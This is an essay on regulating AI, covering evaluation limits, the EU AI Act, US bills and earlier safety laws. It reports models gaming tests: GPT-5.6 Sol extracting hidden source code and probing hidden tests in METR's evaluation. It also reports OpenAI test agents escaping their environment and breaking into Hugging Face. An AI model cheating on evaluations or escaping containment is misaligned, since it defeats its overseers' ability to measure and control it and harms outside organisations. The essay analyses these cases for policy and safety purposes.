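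People who want a model to misbehave search for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random, and they can then share it. Reuel and colleagues calculate that there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Testers can still estimate an average from a random sample of these inputs, but they can't try them all, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

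Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare events. A trial of 3,000 patients can't rule out a side effect that kills one patient in 2,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. This works because a rare side effect usually harms people one at a time, which leaves time to withdraw the drug. If a single failure of an AI system could be catastrophic, even the last row of the table would not reassure a regulator much.

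### Three scores for one model

Testers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

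METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
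|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem, but it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that score's upper limit is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success exaggerates the model's skill at the tasks themselves, though finding a way around a test is also a worrying skill. Under a hypothetical law requiring a licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need one if its cheating attempts were left out or counted as successes, but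 not if they were counted as failures.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgement is reasonable, but it relied partly on evidence from the company being examined. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

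Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Finding no misbehaviour in tests is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have shown some.

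Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model does something harmful in a test, the tester knows the model is capable of it, but if it doesn't, the tester may have worded the request badly or given the model the wrong tools. For this reason, Reuel and colleagues say such tests give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audits

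*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether companies could comply with four common regulatory proposals and whether agencies could enforce them.

Disclosure, in which a company publishes information about its system, is limited by what the company knows. It looks like the easiest approach because an agency can ask for everything "relevant" without understanding how the model works. But under federal guidelines, developers should outline a project's potential impacts, which they may be unable to predict. Other proposals would require explanations of a model's output, though researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model can be explained. The agency also needs experts to decide what to ask for and check the answers. Disclosure may work in the stock market partly because analysts interpret company reports and shareholders sue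 over false ones, but chatbot users usually have neither kind of help. These difficulties apply to California's SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

Registration gives the information to the government instead of the public. Officials would learn which models exist, but the criteria for registering may not match the risk.

Licensing depends most on tests, because an agency has to approve a system before the company may develop or release it. In an earlier policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), the same group says it would take months, if not years, to set up an agency and agree on standards for pre-release tests. Licensing could also protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford to apply. Reuel and colleagues add that licences based on today's evaluations could create a false sense of security.

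An audit needs a clear standard to check against. Guha and colleagues warn in the brief that if standards are easy to bend and companies pay their auditors, audits may become rubber stamps. Even a strict auditor can't easily show that the company is still running the model she examined. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible solution in which secure computers attach a certificate to every answer, so users can check that it came from the audited version. But this takes a lot of extra computing, and the certificate stops matching once the company updates its system.

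Even a workable rule may do little to prevent the harm it targets. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named four possible pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, so restricting chatbots might have achieved little. This comparison is now out of date, given that Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. As an alternative, Guha and colleagues suggested tighter regulation of the laboratories needed to produce a weapon. This is still sensible and doesn't depend on testing AI models.

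### What the law can require without proof

Legislators can regulate AI without requiring proof that it is safe. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes dividing uses of AI into two groups. Where a malfunction would be too dangerous, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the system and take responsibility for its decisions. For uses such as games and spam filters, companies would add warning labels like those on cigarettes.

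This avoids relying on benchmarks, but it makes safety depend on how well people supervise. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, and the Jerusalem researchers themselves worry that supervisors may approve everything. Human approval also does little if an agent acts faster than anyone can read what it is doing.

A law could instead require a safety case, in which the developer makes a main claim, breaks it down into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and lists the assumptions. A reviewer would then look for the weakest point. For OpenAI's tests in July 2026, the main claim might have been that no agent could damage another organisation's systems. No available test can establish that the agents would never attempt this, but OpenAI could have tried to show that they had no route to the internet. Engineers understand networks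 far better than they understand AI models, so a reviewer could have examined that claim for flaws.

The claim would have been wrong, because the agents did find a route, but a reviewer might have found it first. The first unauthorised message in May would also have contradicted any assumption that the agents could not communicate. A law could then require the developer to stop until it had revised its case.

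Safety cases can also combine several safeguards, which reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and separate monitoring software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. If the two fail independently, a forbidden action gets through in fewer than one task in a million. A tester could support that figure with at least 90 per cent confidence if the agent attempted no forbidden action in 3,000 tasks and the monitor caught all of 3,000 deliberate violations. Showing that the agent alone met the same limit would take millions of trials. But the failures may not be independent, because a request that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitor that runs on a similar model.

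After release, monitoring provides evidence from real use. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses and would be used a billion times a day. If the developer first releases it to 1 per cent of users, it will fail about ten times on the first day instead of 1,000, and the developer can still withdraw it. Guha and colleagues recommend that companies report harmful behaviour to the government, as drug companies report side effects, because this would need relatively little money or expertise. They also favour third-party audits under government oversight. But reports alone would probably not have revealed the bias in the hospital algorithm, so regulators also need deliberate checks.

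Monitoring can't protect anyone from a first failure that is irreversible. For that kind of risk, the law has to specify how convincing a safety case must be before development continues. A very high standard may amount to a ban until researchers develop better tests, while a low one lets companies take a risk that nobody can measure.

Governments can also fund the missing science. *Position* (2024) calls for targeted technical research and more technical expertise inside government. Reuel and colleagues list more than 90 research questions, including several about whether evaluations can be trusted. Researchers could, for example, build small models with a known flaw and see how often a test finds it. If the test missed the flaw in 40 out of 100 models, a regulator would know not to rely on a clean result, though the test might do better or worse on the most capable models. Studying how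 models work internally could eventually supply some of the causal theory that *Beyond Benchmarks* says is missing.

Legislatures cannot decide when such discoveries will be made, and agencies will need staff who can use them. Guha and colleagues reported in 2023 that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work for the government.

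## Whether legislatures and regulators can keep up

A regulator with a reliable test would still need a law requiring companies to pass it, and that law would have to fit models that change every few months. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that neither engineers nor officials can predict which abilities a new model will have. OpenAI's o3, for example, solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to be too hard for AI for several years.

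Legislatures and regulators that wait for more information face the dilemma Collingridge described. Kolt and colleagues compare it to an epidemic, in which closing a border helps most before the infection has spread, when officials know least about it.

### The European Union's timetable

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Act takes effect in stages:

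| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; companies must label chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | A ban on "nudification" systems applies |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
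| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years after it proposed the law. The developers' duties applied during the last of those years, but the Commission had no power to enforce them.

The high-risk category includes software for hiring, lending and policing, so those rules deal mainly with present harms. In the summer of 2025, groups of companies asked for a delay of at least two years. They complained, among other things, that a code of practice for general-purpose models, due on 2 May, had still not appeared. TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* quotes a Commission spokesperson's answer: "there is no stopping the clock." The code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. A year later, the EU did postpone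 the high-risk rules, in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus.

The companies' argument was reasonable, because developers can't follow a rule that nobody has explained, as New York's employers found with their bias audits. But job applicants whom software rejects unfairly must wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

The same package shows how fast the EU can act. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. About 11 months earlier, in January, the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after such images, made with its Grok tool, appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Brussels Times (2026) reports that companies that break the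 ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that victims can complain to the authorities or go straight to court.

This was quick partly because legislators were amending an existing Act and did not need a new test, since the image is itself the harm. It is too early to know whether the ban works. The Commission's guidelines on how to apply it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the ban's first day, the Commission also had to use a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

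### Whether the law covers a model under test

Like other product laws, the AI Act mostly begins to apply when a company puts something on the market. Under Article 2(8), it does not cover research, testing or development before a company sells a model or puts it into service. A second exemption covers models that companies build and use solely for scientific research, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as narrow. The exemption for testing matters more here, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal OpenAI test.

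Legal specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies to the incident, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the internet is arguably in such conditions, though OpenAI did not intend this.

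Article 55 offers another route to the same result. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks that arise during development, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)).

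The official's reading gives a sensible result but fits the text poorly, because a model that escapes has not been sold to anyone. The argument from Article 55 is stronger if the company already sells one of the models involved, since its tests of that model no longer come before the sale. The exemption is harder to avoid for a model that only the developer has used. European judges may eventually have to decide.

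American legislators faced the same problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown.

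But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.) The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the structured test ended when the agents reached the internet, but OpenAI would presumably disagree.

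The exclusion spares companies from reporting every instance of bad behaviour that testers deliberately provoke. If they had to, they might send the department too many reports of harmless results, or test less. Legislators could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that a company would have to report any agent that reached someone else's computers.

Another condition may exempt new models at first. The law applies only if a company earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, and a new model has no earnings from that year. It would be exempt if "system" means the model itself, but might not be if "system" means a product such as ChatGPT, which keeps its name when the model changes.

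### From questions to penalties

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)).

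OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about break-ins by their AI agents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission found these voluntary accounts insufficient, and on 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

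The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, 19 weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then planned to release GPT-6.1 but dropped the plan. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not found a violation or fined anyone.

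Some of this delay comes from following a fair procedure. The first requests were "simple" ones, and if a company ignores a simple request, the Commission has to send a second, stricter one before it can fine the company for not responding. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Commission can also order specific changes.

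The largest fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. In the earlier example, each company gained $1 billion a year by skipping a safety test, so a company of this size might still profit after paying the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost the company far more.

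Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the rules are enforced for years. She told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. If the Commission waits until January to open proceedings, that period will be nearly over before it formally accuses anyone.

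### Thresholds that go out of date

The state laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risks. These limits are easy to check, but they miss more capable models as developers achieve the same ability with less computing.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes just over 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency triples every year. After two years, the same ability would take a ninth as many operations.

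| Years from now | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just over 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

New models with this ability would fall outside the American laws within a year and the European law within three. The Kill Switch Act's dollar threshold has the same weakness. The act covers systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing, but at this rate, an ability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $11 million two years later.

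A fixed threshold for training computation would still cover the newest models. Training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. At fourfold growth, a leading developer that uses 10²⁶ operations today would use 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. The threshold can therefore identify the largest companies. It works badly for an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because smaller developers eventually reach that level too.

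A threshold that counts only the computation used in training also misses some improvements in what models can do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer.

Officials could lower the computing threshold every year, but the rules would then cover more models, including harmless ones, and officials would need more people to review them. A direct test for the dangerous ability would be a better criterion if a reliable one existed. Until then, the threshold is more useful for deciding which models to test than which are safe.

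### Too few people to check

When the Commission announced the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators (Report's *В Еврокомиссии создадут офис по искусственному интеллекту*). In July 2026 the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The next month it sent questions to more than 30 companies, roughly one for each new official.

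The Hugging Face case shows how much work a single incident can create. The outside investigators had six days, but an official who spent one minute on each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files would need nearly 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks.

The AI Office can consult an outside scientific panel of 60 experts, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be especially useful when companies don't report everything. It also doesn't have to police all AI, because national authorities enforce the rules for most other systems. They would normally handle a case like Lipps's wrongful arrest, so each of the EU's 27 countries needs its own trained staff.

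Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department have technical staff who test frontier models, but neither can fine a developer. Senators working on a federal bill were still arguing in September over who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Regulators could use AI to keep up with AI. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary because people can't review the behaviour of so many systems by hand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this to legislatures delegating to expert agencies. A legislature knows less than the agency it supervises, so it requires the agency to give reasons, consider the evidence and accept court review. He suggests similar rules for AI. For instance, a system might propose and explain a risk threshold,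 but an accountable person would decide whether to adopt it.

The comparison is limited because a judge can question an official about her reasons, while an AI system may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes research into models' inner workings will help. Until it does, a small agency can save a lot of time by having AI sort through records, but its staff still need to check a sample themselves.

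### States, Congress and other countries

In the United States, states have legislated before Congress, which may either build on their laws or override them. A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, called a floor, or a limit that they may not, called a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, the state's deadline would survive only if the federal law set a floor.

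As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that blocks stricter state rules. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws.

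Companies have a reasonable argument for a ceiling, since 50 state definitions of an incident would create a lot of paperwork and might add little safety. But a ceiling is riskier for a technology that changes quickly. If a federal law misses something, as the Kill Switch Act might miss break-ins during tests, states can correct the mistake under a floor but have to wait for Congress under a ceiling.

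Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. However, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will need four more votes from Republicans such as Moran. They will also need President Trump's signature or the two-thirds of each house required to override his veto, which would take another 11 senators and 31 representatives beyond their own members if everyone votes.

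Legislators also have to agree among themselves. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. States may act faster, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same election.

No American or European legislature can pass laws for China. The EU's AI Act does apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), and the Commission's requests to Chinese companies show that it intends to use this power. But its strongest sanction is to shut a company out of the European market, which does not worry a company with no European customers, even though its AI agents could still break into European computers.

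Enforcing the law against American companies strains the EU's relations with the United States. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned it of "a very big price". This gives the Commission a reason to hesitate before acting against OpenAI and Anthropic, even if its legal case is sound.

The United States has tried to limit what Chinese developers can build by restricting their access to advanced chips. Those developers could still rent time on restricted chips in data centres outside China until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington also announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The channel could help if an AI agent in one country attacked systems in the other,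 because each government would know whom to call. It does not oblige either country to restrict its companies.

### Laws that can change without a new vote

One way legislators can keep a law from going out of date is to let somebody else update the details. The AI Act is hard to amend, but the Commission can change certain provisions through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers in the Act. Technical standards and the code of practice can also change without a new Act. Kolt and colleagues point out that it is unclear what information the EU would need before it added a use of AI to the high-risk list. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every case.

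Delegation has become less reliable in the United States. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Kill Switch Act passes, the Department of Homeland Security might decide that a test stops being "structured" once an agent escapes from it. A court that found the phrase ambiguous would probably have accepted that reading before 2024, but a judge could now adopt the company's reading instead.

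The Court also expects Congress to be very explicit when it lets an agency decide a question of major importance, and whether to halt a leading AI model might be such a question. Congress can reduce both problems by spelling out the power it is giving, for example by stating that the department may raise or lower the computing threshold every year. This works for changes that legislators can foresee, but they delegate largely because they can't foresee them all.

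A review clause makes legislators or officials reconsider a law at set times. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. But a review can loosen a law as well as tighten it. The AI Omnibus, though not the product of that yearly review, tightened the Act by banning nudification systems and loosened it by postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

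Emergency powers, such as those in the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, are faster but depend on the government knowing about the emergency. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so no official could have ordered a stop to it in time. Such an order would be more useful for stopping a danger that builds over weeks or for keeping a company from restarting after a failure.

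Legislators can also write a duty so broad that it needs no updating. The Senate negotiators' draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty has no computing threshold to go out of date, and it could cover a model that is still being tested. But a developer may not know what it requires until a court decides, probably after something has gone wrong.

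Even a broad legal duty can fail to cover unforeseen harms. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and Kolt and colleagues object that this neglects how unpredictably failures can spread between connected systems. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could foresee hundreds of its agents organising an attack through a message board. That defence would be much harder to sustain after the Hugging Face case.

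## What earlier safety laws achieved and what they relied on

Medicines, cars and aircraft became much safer during the twentieth century, and legislators regulated all three. How much credit the laws deserve depends on what else was available, such as a good way to test the product and people able to investigate failures. New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software is a much smaller example, but it is one of the few AI laws that have been in force long enough to study their results.

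### An elixir and a sleeping pill

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, an American company could sell a medicine without telling the government about it first. To stop a seller from falsely promising a cure, officials later had to prove that the seller intended to defraud people. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how a former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government presented the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the salesman.

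In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken the law only by using the word "elixir", which the rules reserved for medicines containing alcohol. *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts that a stricter bill had been stuck in Congress for five years before the public outcry got it passed. The new law required manufacturers to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, although they could sell it if the agency didn't respond in time.

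This law kept thalidomide off the American market. The sleeping pill caused thousands of birth defects in other countries, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved it. However, the law hardly covered experiments on patients. The manufacturer had already supplied tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and some of the women who took them had babies with birth defects.

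In October 1962 Congress closed this gap by telling officials to regulate drug trials and to require patients' informed consent. It also made companies prove through "adequate and well-controlled studies" that a drug works. The FDA had to approve each drug explicitly, and companies had to report harmful effects that appeared later.

Companies could meet the new standard because researchers had recently learned how to run such studies. In 1906 few companies would have known how to comply. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Within six months, 14 of the 52 patients on bed rest alone had died, compared with 4 of the 55 who also received streptomycin. When the FDA and outside experts applied the 1962 standard to drugs already on sale, they judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

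The main complaint about the system was that it was slow. In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees for reviews, which allowed the FDA to increase its reviewing staff by 60 per cent. Meadows reports that by 2002 the FDA aimed to finish each review within ten months. Trials also miss some dangers. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, because a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

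### Seat belts and riskier driving

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the features that became compulsory in those years, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards and can sell them without prior approval. The government then tests a sample and can order recalls. Testing cars after they go on sale is practical because inspectors can buy the same models as the public and crash-test them.

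About 24 Americans died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, about 5 in 1960 and 1.3 in 2023. The rate fell by about 4 per cent a year before 1960 but by less than 3 per cent a year after 1966. Cafe Hayek (2006), an economics blog, credits the earlier fall to rising incomes and buyers' demand for safety. But the rate rose slightly in the six years before the 1966 safety act, to 5.5, and fell by about 40 per cent in the ten years after it. Fuel shortages and a lower national speed limit contributed to that fall, so the dates alone cannot show what the law achieved.

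The economist Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that people drive less carefully when a crash is less likely to hurt them. He estimated that this cancelled out the benefit of new safety features, because deaths among people outside the car rose as deaths inside it fell.

Invented figures show what his theory predicts. If 40,000 car occupants and 10,000 pedestrians died each year, and safer cars cut an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by a fifth, total deaths would fall from 50,000 to 42,000 provided driving didn't change. If drivers then had 19 per cent more crashes of every kind, the total would return to about 50,000, including about 1,900 more pedestrians than before. If they had only 5 per cent more crashes, the law would still save 5,900 lives a year.

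Later studies mostly found a smaller effect on driving than Peltzman did. Robertson (1977) argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that pedestrian deaths had not changed. When he separated cars from motorcycles and removed measures he considered misleading, Peltzman's model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* found the original equations too unstable to support predictions. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some, but concluded that the engineering improvements "appear to swamp" it. The law probably saved many lives, though fewer than crash tests alone would suggest.

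It also depended on other laws. In the early 1980s, only about one American in seven wore a seat belt, though carmakers had been installing them for more than a decade. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and about nine in ten now do.

### Crashes, near misses and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an aircraft's design before American airlines can use it. Under its guidelines, a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this in the air would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance of several failing together. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

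The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions. The board can't fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to hide information from it.

Pilots also report mistakes that did no damage. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send such reports to NASA, which removes the pilots' names and shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty.

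Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. Better engines and flight simulators helped, but such steady progress would have been hard without finding out why earlier aircraft crashed.

The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. New software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees because they knew the designs best, as it had done with manufacturers for decades. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result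 catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA sent pilots a warning but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first. The FAA had the information and authority it needed to ground the aircraft. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers in December 2020.

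### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. About five months later, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that gave the program's score more weight would need an audit. Outsiders can't tell a company that ignores the law from one that uses no such software, a problem the study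 calls "null compliance".

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants, although the law would not cover all of it. The city has no public collection of the audits, and some companies or auditors overwrote the previous year's report with the new one.

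The published results are also incomplete. If software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 80 per cent of the men's. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies use as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. But if the software also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true figure would be 67 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data like this could often conceal a violation of the rule.

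An employer may keep using software that fails the four-fifths test, since Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, though other discrimination laws still apply. A single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad result could provoke a discrimination case that costs far more, so an employer might prefer to risk the fine. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the published ratios were above 80 per cent, perhaps partly because employers with worse results did not publish them.

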